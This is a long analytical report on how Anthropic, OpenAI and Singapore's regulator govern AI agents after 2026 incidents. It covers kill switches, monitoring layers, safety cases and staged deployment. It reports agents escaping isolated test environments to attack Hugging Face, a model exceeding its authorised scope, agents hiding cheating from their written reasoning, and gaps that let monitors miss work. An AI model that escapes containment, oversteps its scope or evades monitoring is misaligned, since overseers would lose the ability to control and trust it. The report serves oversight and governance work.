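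Anthropic's pauses over the summer are some evidence for its side of the argument, since no clause required them. The old pledge might not have covered these tests, because it concerned the development of more capable models and the fault lay in a contractor's network settings. But the pauses were also fairly easy to make, since they lasted weeks, covered testing and part of training, and came when every developer was under scrutiny. They are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its place to a rival for a year, which is the situation the old pledge was for.

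A written commitment also gives other people something to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Without a written threshold, METR could only have offered a general opinion about the danger. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that, on the day METR published its review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

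Published commitments can also help inside a company. Anthropic says it publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly because many of the goals need different departments to work together. An engineer who wants to keep a test closed is in a stronger position if she can point to a published condition than if she has to persuade a manager that the risk is serious.

The most useful condition for the summer pauses would have been one for restarting. Anthropic did set conditions for resuming external testing, but it wrote them during the pause and can change them. It could have made a narrow commitment beforehand that no outside cyber test would resume until either the tester had shown that the environment could not reach the internet or Anthropic had approved the access in writing. That would not have required Anthropic to fall behind anyone, so the argument against unilateral pledges hardly applies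 to it.

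## OpenAI's approval, monitoring and stopping of agent work since July 2026

OpenAI restarted its hacking test on 7 July, only days after agents had taken over one of its internal services. No published rule required anyone to show that the next run would be safe. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has written such rules and built some of them into the software that runs its models. The most detailed example is Control Room, a service announced on 9 November that can cut a research job off from the model it uses. It is probably the clearest published case of a company tying its own approval to a technical control, though nearly all the evidence that it works comes from OpenAI.

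### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first responded to the attack by pausing the research runs in which a frontier model (one of its most capable) could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, and staff then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could resume.

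On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff studied smaller ones. OpenAI later said that this did not halt all research.

The reasons for the pause were the attack and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for hacking skills in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of that policy, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Neither rule seems to have covered the July prototype, because OpenAI had not classed it as Critical and did not plan to release it.

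The August announcement also set a rule for doubtful alerts. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it calls the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, before this rule, on-call staff had let the hacking test continue after an alert.

In July, OpenAI had described a less strict arrangement for employees using a model built for long tasks. A monitor could pause the session and alert the user, who could resume it after deciding that the alarm was false. This left the decision with the person who wanted the task finished. The August rule involves three teams, at least one of which has no stake in the result.

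OpenAI made monitoring a requirement for training and testing its stronger models with tools, instead of leaving it to each team. This matters because OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a team that could switch it off would free about a sixth of its total.

### What goes into a safety case

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its "aspirational north star" is a full safety case of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

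The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists much of what the guidelines propose. The table's last column suggests what a sceptical reviewer could ask for, and does not come from OpenAI.

| Part of the case | What OpenAI proposes | Evidence a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Agents and people check the tasks; automated graders penalise attempts to cheat | A random sample of 100 tasks, with the number that a model could pass by cheating |
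| Awareness of tests | Developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further work | The level, and who chose it |
| Containment | Staff use models from the same training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch | A list of those services, with the date of the last attack on each |
| Monitoring | A live monitor misses as few harmful actions as possible, alerts an on-call person and can pause the run | The share of deliberately planted violations that the monitor caught |
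| Records | Developers store transcripts where nobody can alter them | An attempt to edit an old transcript, which should fail |

The containment row would have been useful in July, because a developer who had to list every service an agent could access would probably have listed the one the agents used as a message board.

But a well-structured safety case can still have a false premise if staff don't pass on warnings. Someone writing a safety case before the July restart would have had to argue that the agents could not reach the internet. Evidence from the team that had seen unauthorised internet access in May could have refuted this, but only if the writer or reviewer had heard about it.

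The guidelines were also narrow in scope. The Indian Express notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, not training. Six weeks later, in its description of Control Room, OpenAI extended the requirement to every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations.

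### One agent job in Control Room

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the steps an OpenAI researcher follows to have, for example, 200 agents spend a night repairing faults in a copy of an accounting program. She first needs an approved safety case that covers the job. When she starts the job, her code requests a unique identifying number for it from Control Room.

The agents' models run on inference engines, the software that turns a request into a model's output. Each time an agent needs to decide its next step, the code sends the engine a request with the identifier attached. The engine responds only after checking with Control Room that the job still has permission.

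If a monitor detects an agent trying to reach a server outside the test, the monitor or an engineer can order OpenAI's Control Room to stop the job. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines then reject its requests. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, they do so whichever model or server the job tries to use, while other researchers' jobs continue. In sufficiently serious cases, OpenAI lets the monitor give the order without waiting for a person.

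In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises that the model's output will end within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay exists because the engines handle so many requests that the system stores recent permissions for a short time, so an engine may briefly act on an old one. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If each of the 200 agents takes a step every ten seconds, they could take about 700 more steps in 35 seconds. That is a lot if they are attacking something, but little compared with a whole night's work.

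OpenAI put the check in the engines because its researchers write their own job code and change it constantly. A stop function inside that code would work only if each researcher had built it properly. There are far fewer engines, and they all work similarly, so a small team can maintain one check that covers everyone. A purchasing agent's payment service has the same advantage, since every order must go through it.

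If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. This stops the research, so somebody will notice within minutes and want it repaired. The lapse with the £500 cap, by contrast, left the purchasing agent with more freedom.

Control Room also gives people a reason to look for a way around it. Clubic reports that agents and scripts constantly search OpenAI's systems for engines that someone has started without Control Room, by mistake or on purpose. Such a search might have found the version of the July prototype that staff overlooked.

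Control Room cuts off the model, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running after the stop without further output from the model. The same would be true of a program an agent had already started on someone else's computer, such as those the July agents ran on Hugging Face's servers.

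### Is the approval enforced?

The stop order works even if the safety case is poor, because the engine checks only whether the job has permission. But approval is useful only if someone reads the safety case and is willing to reject it.

Raj and CIOL report that an agent job must be linked to an approved safety case, but neither reports that Control Room refuses an identifier to a job without one. If it does, a researcher who forgets the safety case gets an error message. If it only records the link, the rule depends on researchers following it and on somebody checking afterwards. OpenAI could test this by trying to start a harmless job without an approved case and publishing the result.

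Even a strict check can establish only that an approval exists. A researcher could copy last month's safety case, change the title and send it to a colleague who has ten others to read that day. If the colleague approves it, Control Room will treat the job exactly like one that three experts examined for a week. The reviewers at the software company with rising numbers of pull requests faced the same pressure, and their silent approvals roughly doubled. OpenAI could publish how many safety cases its reviewers reject or send back, which would give outsiders some idea of whether the approval is more than a formality.

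Clubic notes that no independent body has published a check of Control Room, and CIOL reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design looks sound as described, but it is harder to judge whether people use it promptly. The best evidence is an incident from before Control Room was announced.

### Eighteen minutes to a reviewer in September

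In September, a model in a live training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

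The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The incident happened on 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days if it began that day. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months.

The 18 minutes run from the breach to the moment when a person started reading, while Control Room's 35 seconds run from a decision to stop until the model's last output. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show whether OpenAI has become faster. Neither shows how long OpenAI's staff took to cut off the run, which was two and a half hours according to Clubic.

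| Part of the September response | Time taken | What Control Room would change |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to the alert | Up to 15 minutes | Nothing |
| From the alert to the start of a person's review | 3 minutes | Nothing, unless the monitor stops the job itself |
| From the start of the review to the decision to stop | Not public | Nothing, unless the monitor stops the job itself |
| From the decision to the model's last output | Not public | It would take at most 35 seconds |

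The steps in the third and fourth rows together took a little over two hours, and how much Control Room would have helped depends on how that time was divided between them. If the reviewer decided after ten minutes and engineers then spent two hours finding a way to halt the run, Control Room would have ended it about half an hour after the breach. If the team spent the two hours deciding, Control Room would have saved almost no time. Even if the reviewer had decided immediately, the run would have continued for about 18 and a half minutes after the breach.

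The team may have spent much of the time deciding. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the early alert let the team investigate while the run was still under way. That may have helped the team understand the model, but it seems to conflict with the August rule. Reaching the internet from a sealed environment looks like a breach of a critical security boundary. If the rule applied, the team should have paused the run within about 48 minutes of the breach unless it could show that the alarm was false. The alarm was real, and the run continued for at least another hour and a half.

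OpenAI may have classed the alert differently, or engineers may have ordered a stop early and struggled to carry it out. Building Control Room seven weeks later would make sense if stopping the run had been hard. A log with the time of the decision to stop would show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's response in September was still much better than in July, when responders took more than twice as long after an alert to begin stopping the test, and the attack on Hugging Face was already over. OpenAI had also built the alert into the training run, so it didn't need anyone outside the company to notice first.

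The condition for restarting in October was also better than the one after the July repairs. OpenAI resumed training with the models offline, and someone can test whether they are offline before a run begins.

### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitoring system that sends these alerts. Each layer of the system is more thorough and more expensive to run than the last. Cheap detectors first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent can reconstruct the whole episode if something looks wrong. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records.

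That last comparison could catch the kind of case that Anthropic's reasoning monitor would have missed, because a network log records a connection to a real organisation regardless of what the model believed.

OpenAI tested the system on the recorded behaviour of the agents from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that responders would have had time to intervene.

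The result is encouraging for detection, but the test was fairly easy. OpenAI had expanded the system because of this attack, so its engineers knew what the monitor needed to find. The replay also used recorded agents, which can't react to being watched. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no outside validation has been published.

An alert would also have had to lead someone to stop the run, and the 27 June alert did not. If OpenAI had given the alert to on-call staff who did not know it was an exercise and recorded whether they stopped the run, as companies do with unannounced fire drills, the replay would be a better guide to what would happen now.

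The replay also doesn't show whether a future agent would be as easy to monitor. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Lowering a model's reward whenever the monitor objects to its reasoning can teach it to write more innocent-looking reasoning. So when a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data.

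Keeping the monitor's flags out of training means that the model may be rewarded for something the monitor recognised as misconduct. To limit this, OpenAI's guidelines call for separate graders that penalise cheating without seeing the model's reasoning. A team whose model cheats three weeks before release will still be tempted to use the monitor's flags as a penalty, because that would make the flags disappear. The monitoring results would then look better, but the monitor would detect less misconduct. A rule against this, enforced by someone outside the team, is almost essential if people are to trust the monitor over several rounds of training.

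Monitoring also covers more work than before. OpenAI reports that it monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-use setting for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most of the work of less capable models above a certain level. The July test was missed because of a similar gap in monitoring, so it would be useful to know which work is not monitored and who decided to leave it out.

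### Reviews between three stages

On 18 November, two days after California sued the company, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained how these measures fit together. A model goes through three stages, with a safety review before it can move to the next one.

| Stage | What happens | What OpenAI relies on most | How it can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test the model in isolated environments, with no live internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring | Control Room |
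| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | The model's own good behaviour and limits in the surrounding system, with monitoring whenever it uses tools | Some critical alerts pause the work automatically |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | The same, with monitoring adapted to customers' privacy | Separate systems for withdrawing a released model |

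The order is sensible because OpenAI gives a model the least access during training, when it knows least about how the model behaves. Each review is a stage gate at which reviewers are supposed to judge whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and access.

Moving a model from research to internal deployment is a big step because employees can then give it access to real files, for example by asking it to reorganise a shared folder. No agent in the research stage should have that access. Before 2026, public attention went mainly to the last gate, before release, because a release affects customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not passed any gate, because OpenAI was still testing them, so a review between stages would not have caught them. The safety case for each research job is meant to address this problem.

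It is less clear who makes the final decision at each gate. Under the 2025 policy, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

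In the November description, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. Perhaps "may" only reflects that routine cases don't need senior attention, since a company that runs thousands of research jobs can't send each one to its board. It could also mean that the people running a project choose which decisions to escalate, and managers under pressure are poor judges of which of their own decisions need review.

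OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing the cases that must go to the advisory group. An obvious one is restarting any work that staff had stopped for a security reason. That entry would have covered the July restart, and somebody would have had to ask both the May team and the on-call staff what they had seen.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI writes that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had planned to release the model in October, and that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

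Shelving a finished product is better evidence of restraint than pausing tests, because the company gives up sales. But OpenAI gave up less than it seems, since it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra in early September and customers could use that instead. The timing also makes it hard to tell what led to the decision. It became public about a week after the September incident, when any company would have hesitated to release a model that overstepped its limits.

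It is not publicly known which review found the problem, whether anyone argued for release, or what happened to the model afterwards. A model that exceeds its scope is a risk to OpenAI's own systems too, so the finding should arguably have kept it out of internal deployment. If employees went on using it, OpenAI's standard for release was stricter than its standard for internal use, which was the weakness of the older policy.

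### Who checks OpenAI's checks

So far, OpenAI has written the rules, run the software and been the main source on how well both work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding could avoid the limits of a short visit like that of Wijk and colleagues, because someone who is there every week can see how staff treat ordinary alerts as well as famous ones.

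In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside them. Critics complained that the access under these agreements was too narrow.

Narrow access would be a serious limitation in this case. All four organisations specialise mainly in models, and an assessor could learn a lot about how GPT-6 Astra behaves without finding out why staff took two and a half hours to stop a training run. To find that out, she would need the alert logs, the rejected safety cases and permission to interview on-call staff. Outside assessors can still be useful on limited terms, as METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards when they reviewed them in October.

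An embedded assessor with wider access could test Control Room in an afternoon. She could ask a researcher to start a harmless job without an approved safety case and see whether it runs. She could order a stop at a time she chooses and measure the delay. She could have an engineer disconnect Control Room from a small group of test engines and check that they refuse all requests. None of these tests would require OpenAI to reveal its models' inner workings, so confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse them.

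It is harder to ensure that an assessor can act on the faults she finds. If her contract lets OpenAI decide what she publishes, she depends on the company's goodwill. An agreement could let her take a serious unresolved finding straight to the board committee, without the approval of the managers she is assessing. The voluntary White House accord that OpenAI signed in September also provides for outside auditors, but they would have the same problem without a route to the board.

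Outside assessors at one company still can't determine whether its standards are high enough. A proposal from about 1 December calls for thresholds shared between companies. This could help with the problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its pledge, because a developer that stops at a shared threshold knows its rivals are supposed to stop there too.

But companies would need to use the same test as well as the same limit. Suppose they agree not to release any model that exceeds its authorised scope in more than 1 in 1,000 test runs. One company gives its agents short tasks that always have a solution, and its model oversteps twice in 10,000 runs. Another uses long tasks, some of them impossible, and its model oversteps 30 times in 10,000. The first model passes and the second fails, even if both would overstep equally often on the same tasks. The second company would then have a commercial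 reason to make its tests easier. An assessor who gave both models the same tasks would remove that reason, if both companies allowed the assessor access.

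## Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI

Singapore's government has written advice for any organisation that uses AI agents, whether it builds or buys them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their new rules for themselves after their own agents had caused trouble. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the advice at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the advice as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents.

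The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026. This is the latest version, and IMDA updated it on 5 June to add a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD. The framework is separate from the Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for research.

IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions, which combine planning, organisation and architecture in different proportions. The dimensions form a cycle, so a firm that notices something unusual while monitoring an agent should reassess the risks.

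### Assess and bound the risks upfront

This dimension is mostly about planning. A firm first asks whether the task needs an agent, since an ordinary program with fixed steps may do it better. It then judges how severe and how likely a failure would be, and IMDA lists factors for both.

| What makes a failure worse | What makes a failure more likely |
|---|---|
| Little room for error in the field, or many critical processes that rely on the agent | More freedom for the agent to choose its own steps |
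| Access to sensitive data, especially if the agent can store it between sessions | A complex task |
| Access to outside systems, which the agent could overload or leak data to | Exposure to outside systems, through which attackers can reach the agent |
| Permission to change data, or a wide range of tools | An outside supplier that limits what the firm can see and control |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | Several agents that interact |

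IMDA gives no weights or thresholds, so two firms could rate the same agent differently. Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells office automation software, turned similar factors into a procedure for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What Dayos lets the agent do |
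|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Complete them once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to production systems, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

The last row is an outright limit on autonomy for high-impact work. Dayos plans to reconsider this limit for specific actions once better safeguards have proved effective in practice.

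The first row is more debatable. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to payroll files, revoking it later won't undo the disclosure of salaries. The user who requests access also confirms the agent's proposal. Dayos may limit the kinds of access the agent can grant, but it doesn't mention doing so. A firm that copies the scheme should score each access request by what the user would be able to see or do.

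After choosing a task, the firm sets limits on the agent. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, having it follow a written procedure where one exists, and planning how to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. Lemkin had only prompt instructions when he used Replit.

Each agent should also have its own identity, which the firm issues from a central register and ties to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The agent's permissions should expire, and it should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule alone would not have prevented the interruption at Amazon, where the operator's own permissions were too broad.

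The architecture depends on planning, since a firm can't restrict an agent to what its task needs until it has decided what the task is. But the risk score also depends on the architecture, because an agent that works on a copy of the data can do less harm than one that works on the original. A firm can therefore lower the score by changing the design.

MSD, which has 75,000 employees, similarly makes its approvals depend on its technology. It sorts agents into five levels of agency and reviews agents with more freedom more thoroughly. It is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. By default, it confines agents that come with a supplier's product to that supplier's own systems.

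### Make humans meaningfully accountable

In IMDA's example of how a firm might divide the work, leaders decide what agents may be used for and how staff escalate problems; product teams build, test and monitor the agents; security teams set basic protections and attack the system to find weaknesses; and users follow the rules and report faults. PwC Singapore, whose agents draft sections of internal reports, also names an owner who stays accountable for that use.

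IMDA's list of duties does not give anyone the power to stop or restart an agent, although IMDA advises elsewhere that firms halt agents after serious alerts. The duties are only examples, so a firm can add one for stopping and restarting agents. Given OpenAI's restart in July, naming who decides whether to restart an agent seems as important as naming who can stop it.

A firm stays accountable for an agent it buys. IMDA advises the firm to settle security, performance and data protection terms in the contract, and to ask the supplier what the agent can do and how it handles data. The firm should also look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it used. If the supplier can't offer them, the firm should find an alternative or give the agent less to do. A small customer may have little power to change a large supplier's contract, but it can limit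 the agent's tasks without the supplier's consent.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as agents improve, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. This automation bias is similar to the automation complacency that the NTSB described after the Tempe crash.

To counter this, IMDA recommends reserving approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, a firm can require approvers to write down their reasons. It should also train approvers and track how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they answer. Few rejections and very quick answers may mean people are approving without thinking.

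Both signs are ambiguous, because an agent that is nearly always right also produces few rejections. Suppose a reviewer receives 630 requests a month and rejects six. If the agent made six mistakes, she may have caught them all, but if it made 30, she missed at least 24. Her manager could estimate how many mistakes she misses by slipping in some requests he knows to be wrong and counting how many she rejects.

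Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets approval requirements by risk in CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs the user's approval to edit them, run commands or fetch anything from the web. Approval to edit files lasts one session, while approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language and asks for fresh approval of suspicious ones, even if the user has approved similar commands before. Users and organisations can loosen the settings for low-risk projects.

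The longer-lasting approval covers commands, which is odd because a command can do more damage than an edit to one file. The check for suspicious commands compensates for this only if it detects them. Tencent gives no figures on how often users reject a request.

The software must also be built to hold an action at a checkpoint until someone responds. IMDA advises that the system should refuse the action by default if the approver is unreachable or the approval service fails, much as OpenAI's engines refuse requests when Control Room is down.

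### Implement technical controls and processes

Most of the controls in this dimension are architectural. IMDA suggests strict formats for what an agent sends to its tools, lists of trusted servers, and limits on how often an agent may use a tool. It accepts that a model may be a better safeguard than a fixed rule when the risk is hard to define, as with harmful text.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells secure data processing, describes how it controls its payroll agent with limits that a person sets and hardware enforces. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential specifying which employees' records it may use and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details. If the director sets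 the maximum too high, the hardware will still enforce that maximum.

Firms should test the whole sequence of an agent's actions before release, and repeat the tests because an agent may act differently each time. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, did this for City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company worried about data leaking between its own staff. Knovel logged in as users with restricted access and asked indirect questions about data they weren't allowed to see, such as one hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

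Tests should resemble real conditions, but IMDA warns against giving agents access to real systems too early. The incidents at Irregular show what can go wrong when a test has an open connection.

Release should be gradual, so that early mistakes affect fewer people and systems. A firm can start with experienced users, fewer tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, did all three when it released two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025. It gave them only to its own employees, who could use them on less critical systems but could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

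Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging, a list of approved connections and an isolated environment for using them, then had testers attack these safeguards. It added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published version 1.5. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to contractors. It planned to open the approved connections to its own developers first.

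GovTech also changed the safeguards after the first phase. Users can now choose a sandbox where agents run some commands without asking each time, so human approvers have less to read. GovTech also dropped a complicated local set-up that had put developers off. Both changes make people less likely to work around the rules. GovTech has not published the conditions the first phase had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a stage gate or just judged that the time was right.

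IMDA advises firms to prioritise logging high-risk actions after an agent's release and to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. Nobody should be able to delete the logs of a failure. Firms should also list the changes that require a new review. Switching models, as Lemkin did before the Replit deletion, may require a full review.

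The architecture depends on the organisation here too. Software can halt an agent at any hour, but someone has to find out why before the agent restarts.

### Enable end-user responsibility

IMDA's advice on informing customers and other outsiders is almost entirely organisational. It recommends telling them that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and decide, and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Workday, which makes finance and human resources software, gives users factsheets on what its agents can and can't do. A firm has to settle an agent's limits before it can write such a factsheet.

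Employees who work with agents also need training in how agents fail. IMDA warns that if agents do the simple tasks that new staff learn from, people may lose the skills they need to take over when an agent breaks down. Losing these skills would also weaken human checkpoints, because a person who has never done a task is a poor judge of whether an agent has done it well.

### Results from the case studies

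The organisations supplied the case studies in version 1.5, and IMDA invites others to send theirs. Few of them include results.

| Who reported it | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Replaced its old IT request system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences | Cost |
| Cyber Sierra, whose agents fill in security questionnaires | Cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong | Speed |
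| Google and three Singapore government agencies | In tests, an agent that helps people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application didn't need | Behaviour |

Only the last result concerns something an agent did wrong and could embarrass the organisations behind it. No company reports the number of errors before and after it introduced a limit. The time saved at the financial institution does not measure accuracy, and someone who used to spend 100 hours on the answers may now read them very quickly.

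### A refund agent from plan to withdrawal

Suppose an online kitchen equipment shop receives 70 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. The agent would spend the shop's money and read messages from strangers, and refunds are hard to recover. However, most refunds are small, and the shop can limit the total.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, but it also describes a level of autonomy at which only payments above a set amount need it. The shop sets such a limit, because approving all 70 refunds by hand would leave the agent with little to do. It also lets the agent grant refunds but never refuse them, because a payment limit doesn't protect a customer whose claim the agent wrongly rejects.

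| Requests a day | Kind of request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Up to £50, and the agent would pay | The agent pays, at £25 on average |
| 21 | £50 to £200, or the agent would refuse | A person decides |
| 7 | Over £200 | Staff handle it without the agent |

The payment service enforces these limits. It sends money only to the card that paid for the order, once per order, and never more than the price. It also caps the agent's own payments at £1,500 a day; they total about £1,050 on a normal day. The agent can read orders but can't change them, and it has its own account.

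*Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated* (Glassman, 2026), a consultant's opinion piece, suggests that a customer service agent should hand over any conversation about a safety issue or a legal claim to a person. The shop adopts this rule because a customer who was burned by a faulty pan needs more than a £30 refund. The rule depends on the agent recognising such messages, so the shop also uses software to search for words like "burn" and "lawyer".

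Four people are responsible for the plan. The managing director decides whether to use the agent and how much it may lose. The head of customer service sets the refund limits, answers complaints and can stop the agent at any time. A payments engineer maintains the checks in the payment service, and the security lead runs the tests and responds to alerts. Only the managing director can restart the agent after a stop, and she must first hear from the security lead. The contract requires the agent's supplier to give notice before it changes the model.

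The security lead follows the four steps in the testing kit that IMDA released in October, as described in CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*: identify risks, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and re-testing. She runs the agent on 300 past requests for small refunds. If it makes no wrong payment, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That could still mean about 13 wrong refunds a month, worth roughly £325, and the managing director decides whether to accept that risk. The security lead also tries to make the agent pay £51, refund an order twice, and pay while the approval service is off. The payment service should block each attempt.

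| Weeks | What the agent does | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Proposes decisions; staff make every payment | Staff agree with at least 97% of its proposed payments |
| 5–8 | Pays up to £20, for one type of product | At most one wrong refund in a random sample of 100 |
| 9–12 | Pays up to £50, for the same products | The same, and reviewers stop at least 18 of 20 planted errors |
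| From 13 | Pays up to £50, for all products | Does not apply; the owners review the agent every quarter |

The agent returns to the first stage if the supplier changes the model or if wrong refunds exceed £500 in a month. If reviewers catch fewer than 18 of 20 planted errors, the shop gives them fewer cases each and retrains them. The agent stops altogether if the payment service ever pays a refund that breaks a limit, because that means the cap has failed.

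The head of customer service stops the agent by cancelling its account with the payment service. New requests then go to staff, who need almost six hours to handle a day's 70 requests at five minutes each. The shop therefore needs staff who still know how to judge a refund, so it has them do the work without the agent one day a month.

The payment service can't detect that a £30 refund was for a pan that was never broken. Someone would find that mistake only by reading the random samples.

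### Evidence of uptake and effect

The framework is voluntary. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes it as a best-practice guide, and much of its advice begins with "organisations should consider".

Some companies seem to have noticed the framework. IMDA says more than 60 gave feedback on the first version. Glassman reports that some leadership teams point to Singapore when she asks which framework they follow, though the answers usually depend on where the company is. Neither fact shows how many firms have changed what their agents can do.

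Better figures exist for the Hiroshima AI Process, another voluntary scheme, in which organisations report how they manage AI risks. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. The Singapore framework's risk factors cover much the same things. The organisations volunteered to report and described their own practices, so the average company probably does less. The figures can't show whether Singapore's advice influenced any of them.

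Nobody appears to have published evidence that the framework reduces harm. In October Teo told Parliament that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

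Independent testing could provide better evidence. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 firms on the October kit and announced the first five accredited testing companies. The framework's acknowledgements also name four of the five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore and Resaro. These four probably know the subject well, but they have a commercial interest in more testing and helped shape the advice that recommends it. Publishing the rate at which each tester finds serious faults would help customers choose between them.

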